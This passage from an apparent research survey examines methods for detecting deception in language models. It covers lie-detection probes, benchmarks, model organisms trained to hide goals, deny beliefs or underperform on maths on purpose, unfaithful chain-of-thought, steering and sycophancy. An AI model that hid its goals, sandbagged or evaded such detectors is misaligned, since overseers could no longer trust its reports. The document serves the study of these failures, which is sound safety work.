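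A more basic problem is that the system prompt determines every training label, so the probe may learn to detect the instruction to deceive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of this. Its probes, also trained on instructed pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.992 on a test where the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the system prompt differed. On role-playing scenarios, where the answers differed, the best probe scored 0.706. The original probe scored 0.964 on those scenarios in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so model size may explain part of the gap.

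### Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench*, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a detector works on several kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four models and their fine-tuned versions wrote themselves, in seven datasets. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, give the results of its instruction-pair probe for Llama-3.3-70B:

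| Kind of lie | AUROC at layer 20 | Same recipe at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a falsehood in a game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Lying on instruction | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Claiming not to know the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

Using layer 40 raises the probe's score on the false claims of ignorance but makes it fail on insider trading, so a researcher who tested only one of these datasets would pick the wrong layer for the other. Even the score of 0.94 is of little practical use, because the layer-40 probe catches none of the 139 false claims of ignorance when its threshold is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. A language model that reads the transcripts did best on the benchmark overall, but it couldn't detect these lies either because nothing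 in the text shows that they are lies.

Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the wrong-answer dataset for Llama, and it disagreed with the reference answer for 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the honest answers. If the checker is right, Llama may not have given a wrong answer in about a third of these "lies".

### Models trained to lie

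Prompted lies are easy to collect, but the more worrying case is a model that lies because of its training. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show the behavior in question. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. For example, an earlier organism trained to treat the user as a woman still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

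Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours, from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One organism believes that the user is female. It uses feminine verb forms when translating a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if asked. On questions unlike its training data, the version built on the better of the two base models acted on this belief 78% of the time. The organisms trained to fail deliberately at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. The researchers then kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief.

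For comparison, they also collected prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and Cooney and colleagues dropped any question that a model got wrong under a neutral prompt. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The picture changed when they moved from prompted lies to the trained organisms:

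| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | Activations averaged over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The activation where the model answers yes or no to being asked if it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | The log-probabilities of yes and no for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
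| Judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reading the reasoning and the answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |

An AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, so the balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.52 don't mean that two of the detectors had lost the signal completely. A detector that catches 5% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks lies above honest answers. The thresholds came from answers to ordinary instructions and seem to have been badly placed for questions about hidden behaviour.

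Training isn't the only reason for the drop. Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt. The instruction-pair probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on these prompted lies too, so it fails on this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on them, which suggests that fine-tuning harms it.

The judge's 0.82 is partly an artefact of how the test's lies were selected. The test included only lies where a filter had found the hidden belief in the model's reasoning, which the judge also reads. The judge depends heavily on written reasoning, as its results on prompted lies show. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which answer without reasoning first.

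### Larger probes on the same organisms

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these organisms. Their training data has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Most transcripts add a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and a truthful or false reply to an existing conversation. The conversation shows which replies are false, so the same labels work for every model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

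Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers at every token of the last exchange. To score an answer, they append the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No". The score is the difference between the two results, so anything in the conversation that raises both equally cancels out.

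Each model organism was asked about the goal it had and about goals it didn't have. It denied them all, so its denial of the real goal was a lie and its other denials were honest. The probes had no access to the organism's reasoning. The table compares the large probe with a much simpler baseline, the model's log-probabilities for "No" and "Yes" when it is asked whether it responded truthfully.

| Organism's hidden behaviour | Probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies caught by the probe | Lies caught by self-report |
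|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers business customers to one cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Overpraises the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Favours itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
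| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Fails at maths on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The detection rates are for a false positive rate of 2%. The often-quoted AUROC of 0.997 is for the first row, the only organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves. Across all eight organisms, the median AUROC is 0.91 for both the probe and the self-report, and both catch about 40% of the lies. So the probe adds little here over asking the model and looking at its probabilities.

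The cloud-provider organism has its goal only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, so its denials of that goal should be true for other users. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged 2% of the denials that it had mostly flagged as lies before. But the AUROC for these denials against denials of other goals was still 0.745. It should be near 0.5 if the goal were completely absent and the questions themselves didn't affect the score. Either some of the belief remains, or questions about this goal raise the probe's score for another reason.

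For the maths organism, Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation brings it up. When they put a maths question and the model's deliberately wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the probe may instead be detecting the wrong answer. If researchers blamed the label whenever a detector failed, no result could count against the detector. In this case, the model's own reasoning did mention the goal.

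Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that didn't involve a trained goal. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that made it switch. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the large probe and the self-report both detected the switched answers almost perfectly. In another test, on Chinese models' answers about politically sensitive subjects, every probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Those scores are less convincing because the honest answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so a probe could partly be recognising the questions.

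### Why the two studies differ

Comparing a balanced accuracy of 0.65 with an AUROC of 99.7% exaggerates the disagreement. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes more closely, using AUROC for both on the seven shared organisms. The Did-You-Lie probe had a median of 0.75 and their large probe had 0.94. They also trained ordinary single-layer linear probes on their new data. These scored between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer, so the larger design accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 gap.

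The rest comes from a mix of other differences that they did not separate. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on answers about which country a city is in, averaged over two base models and used different questions. In this comparison, the large probe also read activations with the model's reasoning still in the context. That reasoning stated the hidden goal, so it may have given the probe some of the same help it gave the judge.

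The size of the probe mattered less when the researchers removed the reasoning and appended the follow-up question. Linear probes averaged over several layers then had a median AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the small transformer. It therefore seems better to start with varied training data and a good follow-up question than with a larger probe. Neither study supports confident claims about whether a single answer is a lie, because even the better detectors miss more than half of the lies from a typical model organism at a 2% false positive rate.

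### Directions from role-play

Researchers can also find a deception direction without examples of lies. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker, and took the mean difference in activations between the two groups. They used a published set of roles and added ten about knowledge, including an expert who feigns ignorance and a novice who sincerely doesn't know. On the five *Liars' Bench* datasets for Llama-3.3-70B, the direction had a mean AUROC of 0.90 at the middle layer, compared with 0.78 for an instruction-pair probe.

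It seemed especially good at detecting false claims of ignorance, with an AUROC of 0.91. But 125 of the 139 lies in that dataset are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial would catch 90% of the lies and 6.75% of the honest answers, which gives an AUROC of

(0.90 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.92

without looking at any activations. A direction built only from the new roles did almost exactly this. At the benchmark's threshold it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

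To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They compared each direction with 1,000 random ones. For this test, they also built a *knowledge direction* by writing the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then computing the mean difference between the two sets.

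| Model | Best main role-play direction | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The top of the range is the value that 97.5% of random directions score below. It is far above 0.5 in Llama and Mistral, probably because the lies and honest denials answer different questions, and many directions pick up differences between questions. Role-play directions score clearly above it only in Mistral. The Gemma test had 34 lies, too few to conclude much from.

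The knowledge direction does better, but it hasn't been shown to represent knowledge. The answerable and unanswerable questions differ enough in topic that a text classifier can tell them apart 95% of the time. An ordinary probe at the same layer does about as well on Llama's identical sentences (0.78). Outside this controlled test, much of the direction's success also depended on wording. On the whole dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.35 after the researchers removed the part that distinguishes denials from assertions.

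Wording is only one of several properties that tend to accompany lies. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models. Half were false statements made in character as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the raw data, the persona prompt predicts the label perfectly, so they also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. Many of the eight published probes they tested then failed. This fits the earlier finding that truth probes shift when a model plays a scholar from 1500.

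They also built three tests in which the true answer goes against something that a probe might confuse with truth:

- *Likelihood.* Worked examples reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong one.
- *The persona's belief.* The system prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- *Compliance.* The model must answer in square brackets, but the correct answer comes in round ones.

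Every published probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including some answers that conflicted with an instruction. Its designers chose the training data with one of the tested problems in mind, so the probe may still fail on a confound nobody has thought of.

### One detector or several

Natarajan and colleagues ask whether a single deception probe is the right goal. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes in Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the facts 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. They conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive, but the two training groups differ only in their prompts, so the result is equally consistent with the probes detecting instructions.

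They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truths, and compared the probes on ten datasets. The standard prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate data, gave 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic because they picked each probe on the test data. When they split a dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

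A fairer test uses lies whose type the researcher knows in advance. On artificial datasets, the probe matched to the type of lie beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16 types. It was among the three best probes for eight types, compared with about three expected by chance if probes were matched at random. Targeting a probe to a known type of lie is worth trying, but the gain is uncertain.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a more general probe using training data from one setting. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.71 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. They then split the activations into principal components and searched for the few that transferred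 best. Probes restricted to about 15 components, with weights still learned from the role-playing data, reached 0.93 and 0.83.

The search used labels from the new settings, which a researcher who needs a general detector won't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the texts at the two extremes of each component and asked it to rate how well the contrast between them would generalise. Keeping the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC to 0.88 for insider trading and 0.66 for underperformance, closing 78% and 25% of the gap to the search result, respectively. The study covers one small model and did not test whether these components affect the model's behaviour.

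### Running a deception study

Researchers should first choose which kind of lie to study, because that choice determines what counts as evidence of the model's beliefs and which honest answers to compare the lies with.

| Kind of lie | Evidence that the model believes otherwise | Honest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Misreports something in the conversation | The conversation states the fact | An accurate report of the same fact |
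| Gives a wrong answer under pressure | It gives the right answer every time without the pressure | Its right answers to the same questions under the same pressure |
| Claims not to know | It answers the question correctly in other conversations | The same sentence after questions that it can't answer |
| Denies a hidden goal | The goal affects its behaviour outside the training data | Denials of goals that it doesn't have |
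| States a falsehood in character | The default assistant consistently states the opposite | A true answer after the same persona prompt |

Training data can be scripted if it covers many situations and the system prompt doesn't predict the label, but the test should use lies the model generates itself. A reasonable first detector is a linear probe used with a follow-up question and scored by the difference between its outputs for the answers "Yes" and "No". It should be compared with the model's own probabilities for those answers, because a probe that doesn't beat this baseline adds nothing as a detector. In a 2026 lie-detection competition that Al Zami and colleagues describe, the winning method among those with access to activations relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

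Two controls matter more for lies than for most concepts. The first repeats the test on lies and honest answers with identical wording and compares the result with random directions. The second, for fine-tuned models, runs the same transcripts through the base model, which doesn't have the secret. For a Llama model fine-tuned to deny knowing the user's gender, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.86 in the fine-tuned model and 0.63 in the base model. If the base model's activations had separated the two groups just as well, the text alone would have been enough to identify the lies.

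The model organism results show that the detector's threshold has to be set using honest answers of the same kind as those in the test. These tests do not cover models trained against the detector, so good results on them don't show whether it would catch a model that has learned to evade it.

Cosine similarity can help explain why a detector fails on a new kind of lie. In Al Zami and colleagues' data, the covariance-weighted cosine between a role-play direction and a probe trained on the new lies accounted for 67% of the variation in how well the direction transferred, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 41%. Neither cosine shows whether what the direction and the probe share represents lying or something else, such as wording.

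Steering tests whether a direction can change what a model discloses. Luikham found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together, so a direction that detects deception well may steer poorly. Al Zami and colleagues put Llama in 27 scenarios where it had an unfavourable fact to hide. Adding the role-play direction cut disclosure from 48% to 20%, while two random directions had no such effect. The answers also took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the direction may have worked by changing the model's style of speech. The same direction had failed the identical-sentence test, so successful steering is not evidence that a direction detects lies.

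## Studying unfaithful reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out or misstates what led the model to its answer. Unfaithful reasoning is in one respect easier to study than lying, because researchers don't need to know what the model believes. They only need to know what changes its answer, which they can find out by changing the prompt.

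### The cue experiment

In the standard experiment, a model answers each question twice. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used this method on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The first run has no cue, and the second adds one that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the answer counts as influenced, and a judge checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers that pass this check.

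The rates ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and they had little to do with model size. They also varied with the cue and the judge:

| Cue | Acknowledged, by one strict judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
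| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All 10,276 influenced answers | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The stricter method uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depends on the cue. The other method accepts any matching phrase and sends only the remaining cases to three language models. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argues for C on other grounds can pass the phrase-matching test and fail the stricter one. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, although Young describes the ranking of models as stable across the two.

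Comparing rates between studies is even riskier. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit cues. The rate also depends on which text the judge reads. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers shown to users.

A model can also switch to the cued option by chance. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected problems that a model got wrong at first and right after a hint. On a fresh run without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Repeating the run without the cue gives a baseline for chance switches. If 24% of answers switch to the cued option with the cue and 4% do so without it, the cue explains about 20 of the 24 points, and the model has no influence from the cue to acknowledge in the rest.

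The experiment covers only influences that the researcher inserted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested pairs of ordinary questions without a cue and found unfaithful answers in 16.3% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Labels before probes

A probe for unfaithful reasoning needs labelled examples, and the text alone isn't enough to label them, because a model that used a cue without saying so may write much the same argument as one that didn't use it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) labelled responses by comparing runs with and without a hint. They gave three models hints towards every option and called a response *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *resistant* if it kept its original answer instead of the hinted one, and *aligned* if it had already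 chosen the hinted option without the hint. Motivated and aligned responses end in the same answer, so the run without the hint is needed to tell them apart.

Among responses that didn't mention the hint, a nonlinear probe applied after the reasoning detected motivated answers better than GPT-5-nano did by reading the reasoning. A probe applied before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole text. But the probes may be detecting wrong answers rather than motivated ones, which is worth checking. If a model is usually right, its aligned answers are mostly correct and its motivated ones mostly wrong, so a probe for wrong answers would also do well on this test.

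An easier way to get labels is to instruct a model to justify a given answer. Angdembay and colleagues found that probes could distinguish such justifications from real solutions in all seven models tested. But when they applied the Llama-3.1-8B probe to wrong answers whose reasoning people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, its AUROC averaged 0.43 across layers. A probe trained on switches caused by hints averaged 0.62, and a probe given only the questions averaged 0.41. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the hint-trained probe failed when the hints came from maths problems (AUROC 0.48), although it worked in an exploratory test with logic problems. Labels from the cue test are therefore better than labels from instructions, but a probe trained on them may still not transfer.

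Detection methods also need separate scores for right and wrong answers. In the human-labelled data, 69% of the unfaithful reasoning led to wrong answers, so predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.70, higher than any of the automatic text measures. A language model acting as judge scored 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

### Omitting a cue and ignoring the reasoning

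Reasoning that doesn't mention a cue may still have produced the answer. A professor's opinion in the prompt could lead a model to examine option C first, and the steps it then writes could lead it to that answer. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a 2025 forum post, argues that unfaithful reasoning often works this way and isn't purely a justification after the fact. A model can also mention the cue and then write a page of reasoning that has no effect on its answer. To detect that, the researcher has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

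Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. One sentence usually accounted for most of the rise in confidence. In gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This largest jump often came 13 to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model, and 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

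When they then changed 20% of the numbers after the jump in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, the answer stayed the same 95% of the time, compared with 61% for numbers before the jump. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because when the later numbers were changed, the model could still copy from the intact derivation. Scalena and colleagues also dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the study doesn't measure how often reasoning is unnecessary from the start. That seems to depend on the kind of model. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that, on commonsense and analytical questions, models distilled from reasoning models relied heavily on their reasoning, while instruction-tuned and reasoning models often used it post hoc.

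Reasoning can be unfaithful even when the answer depends on the written steps. One standard measure removes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability, on the theory that the change should be larger when the reasoning is faithful. Angdembay and colleagues tested this measure against human labels and found an AUROC of 0.35, which means it usually scored unfaithful reasoning higher than faithful reasoning. Their explanation is that a model that solved the problem can fill in a missing step, while a justification built around a given answer stops supporting the answer when a step is removed.

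### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Probes can track the answer as it forms without interrupting the model. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a probe from the mean difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers at the last token before the reasoning, in five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probe predicted the final answer with an AUROC of about 0.99 or more on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

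Adding this direction while the model reasoned flipped answers more often than perpendicular vectors of the same length did. Some of the resulting arguments relied on invented facts, such as Lionel Messi playing basketball. In a reasoning model, neither kind of vector flipped many answers. Because Cox and colleagues steered at every generated token, the flips could also come from a general push towards saying "yes", not only from a changed early decision.

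Even when a probe can read a model's answer early, the answer can still change. On the anachronism task, the probe was near-perfect and the models didn't need their reasoning to answer, but replacing that reasoning with a flawed version still changed more than half of the correct answers in every model.

A probe's advantage over reading the text also depends on question difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, an attention probe could often read DeepSeek-R1's answers to general-knowledge questions from the start of its reasoning, well before a language model could infer them from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the language model both began near chance and improved together. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the general-knowledge questions and up to 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

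A probe trained to predict a model's final answer may instead be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same positions, one for the candidate the model was about to name and one for its eventual answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle, the next-candidate probe was right 97% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. When the model wrote its conclusion, the final-answer probe's accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer to 86% one token before it.

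This doesn't undermine every early reading. When Qwen3-8B answered exam questions, a probe that read all the reasoning so far predicted the final answer much better than the next candidate. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and probe together, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. Training both probes is an easy way to find out which case applies.

### Steering a model to mention the cue

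Steering might correct an omission and not just detect it. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reported success with this, and Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how far it extends. They used Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, and built vectors in three ways:

- A contrastive vector is the mean difference between the model's own responses that mention the cue and those that don't.
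- A synthetic vector uses templated responses instead, so it needs no generation or judging.
- An optimised vector comes from gradient descent. One version makes text about the specific cue more likely, and another a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem.

Linear probes predicted whether a response would mention the cue with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), 0.62 to 0.94 on BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and 0.61 to 0.70 on GPQA (graduate-level science). These figures are optimistic because Nguyen and colleagues chose each probe's layer using the test data. A higher AUROC didn't predict a larger steering effect across cues.

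Steering reliably increased mentions only in Gemma-3 12B. The table shows its results with a contrastive vector and the Stanford professor cue.

| Dataset | Responses that gained a mention | Responses that lost one | Net change | Cue-following answers that didn't mention the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% → 5% |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% → 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% → 37% |

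The GPQA row shows why a study should report losses as well as gains. Before steering, 45% of the GPQA responses didn't mention the cue. Steering added a mention to 22% of all responses, which "recovers" about half of that 45%, but other responses lost their mention, so the net change was only 6 points. The earlier study's headline figure, a recovery of up to 46%, also counts only gains, although the study reported side effects below 5%.

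On MMLU, the model followed the cue about as often with steering (35%) as without it (32%), so steering didn't simply make the cue more persuasive. Responses that both followed and mentioned the cue rose from about 22% to 33% of the total. That accounts for only 11 of the roughly 27 points by which mentions increased, so most of the new mentions were in responses that didn't follow the cue.

Vectors carried over well to other cues and datasets. A transferred vector's effect correlated closely with that of the vector built for the new setting (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with its own effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). The researchers didn't move vectors between models, and new vectors built for the two smaller models had little effect.

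Another possible explanation for this transfer is that adding almost any vector of this size might have the same effect. The optimised vectors worked about as well as the mean differences, despite being nearly perpendicular to them (cosines within 0.04 of zero). Tripling the strength from 2.5 to 7.5 made little difference in Gemma-3 12B. The listed experiments include no random vectors, the usual control for steering, so the study can't rule out this explanation.

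### Hidden Error Awareness

Reasoning may also mislead by sounding confident when the model's activations indicate a mistake. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a word-count classifier on the same step. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

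The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the word counts cover only the first step while the activations also reflect the question. The probe may partly be detecting hard questions. When Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, the probe's average scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations in this model and 0.13 in the 14-billion-parameter one. For normally distributed scores, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.54. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, early in the reasoning, activations added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, though they still helped to separate two answers to one question.

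The researchers then tried to use the signal to correct errors. For steering, they replaced each activation with

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

where v is the probe's direction. With α = 1 this is ordinary ablation, while α = 8 reverses the reading and makes it seven times as large.

| Attempted correction | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = 1 | 53% → 55% | 60% → 61% |
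| Steering, α = 8 | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Letting the probe choose among 12 solutions instead of choosing at random | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Asking the model to revise every solution | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Asking it to revise only solutions known to be wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Copying in activations from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Blending the two solutions' activations equally | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
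| Subtracting the error direction on the patching problems, α = 0.5 | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

Steering gained at most 4 points, and the strength that worked best for the larger model harmed the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Their experiments support the practical claim that none of these methods dependably fixes reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence that the signal isn't causal.

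The mean difference was not tested directly, because steering used the probe's weights, which often steer badly even when the mean difference works. Choosing among solutions tests detection within a single problem, where the probe is weak. A majority vote over the same 12 solutions reached 75% in both models. Asking for revisions tests whether the model can repair a solution. Revision gained only one point even when the model was told exactly which solutions were wrong, so no detector could have made this approach work.

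The patching test copied whole activations between differently worded solutions, so we would expect incoherent output whatever role the error signal plays. Copying only the component along the error direction would be a better test. Patching can work under other conditions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes earlier work in which patching in activations from a chain of reasoning recovered the correct answer even though the chain ended in a wrong one.

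The last row also fits poorly with the claim that every intervention failed, since subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy by 14 points. This gain may well be noise, because all the patching results for that model match whole numbers of correct answers out of 15. If the model was tested on 15 problems, the gain would be two extra correct answers.

### A procedure for one study

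1. **Run the cue test.** Ask every question several times with and without the cue, and estimate how often the answer switches by chance. Record separately whether the reasoning mentions the cue and whether it says that the cue affected the answer. Check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

2. **Test whether the reasoning matters.** Cut it off at several points and force an answer, then change some steps before and after the answer settles. Keep these results apart from the cue labels, because a response can fail either test alone.

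3. **Train probes on the cue labels and apply them over time.** Compare responses that end in the cued answer because of the cue with responses that would have ended there anyway, separately for right and wrong answers. Besides the usual text baseline, include a classifier that sees only the question. To track the answer itself, train a second probe for the next candidate the model will name. One can also track a concept: Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, followed a safety direction through each step and found that inserted errors caused lasting shifts mainly on prompts where such errors changed the model's verdict.

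4. **Steer or patch to test causation.** Start with the mean difference between cue-driven responses that mention the cue and those that don't. Count mentions gained and lost, and check whether the model follows the cue more often. If a pair of prompts differs only in which option the cue names, patching before the reasoning starts avoids the problem of matching up two different arguments.

5. **Use cosine similarity only to compare cues.** Vectors for a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key may point the same way, which would suggest a shared representation of mentioning a cue. But a high cosine may only reflect similar templates. In Gemma-3 4B, the synthetic vectors for Nguyen and colleagues' four cues had an average cosine of 0.88, yet steering that model barely changed how often it mentioned any of them.

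## Studying sycophancy

In the cue experiment, a model that changes its answer to match a professor's opinion is deferring to an authority, whereas sycophancy usually means deferring to the user. A sycophantic model may agree with a false claim, drop a correct answer when the user objects, praise the user, or take the user's side on a matter of opinion. A vector built from one of these behaviours may have little effect on the others, so researchers should specify which one they are studying.

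### Behaviours that share the name

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered models that give in on verifiable facts, 30 covered opinions and only 12 covered praise. They also surveyed 106 experts. Although 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the experts disagreed about which behaviours count. Model rankings also vary by benchmark. For example, Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on a test of personal advice.

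Training can reduce one sycophantic behaviour while increasing another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) scored three families of open models after each stage of training. In all three, the finished assistant abandoned correct answers less often than the pretrained model but agreed with users' opinions more often. In SmolLM3, for example, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 66% to 43%, while the rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 71% to 92%.

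Each behaviour has a counterpart in which the model does much the same thing for a good reason.

| Behaviour | Sycophantic case | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | The user thinks 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees | The user thinks it is 6, and the model agrees |
| Dropping a correct answer | The model says 6, the user objects, and the model changes to 5 | The model says 5, the user objects, and the model changes to 6 |
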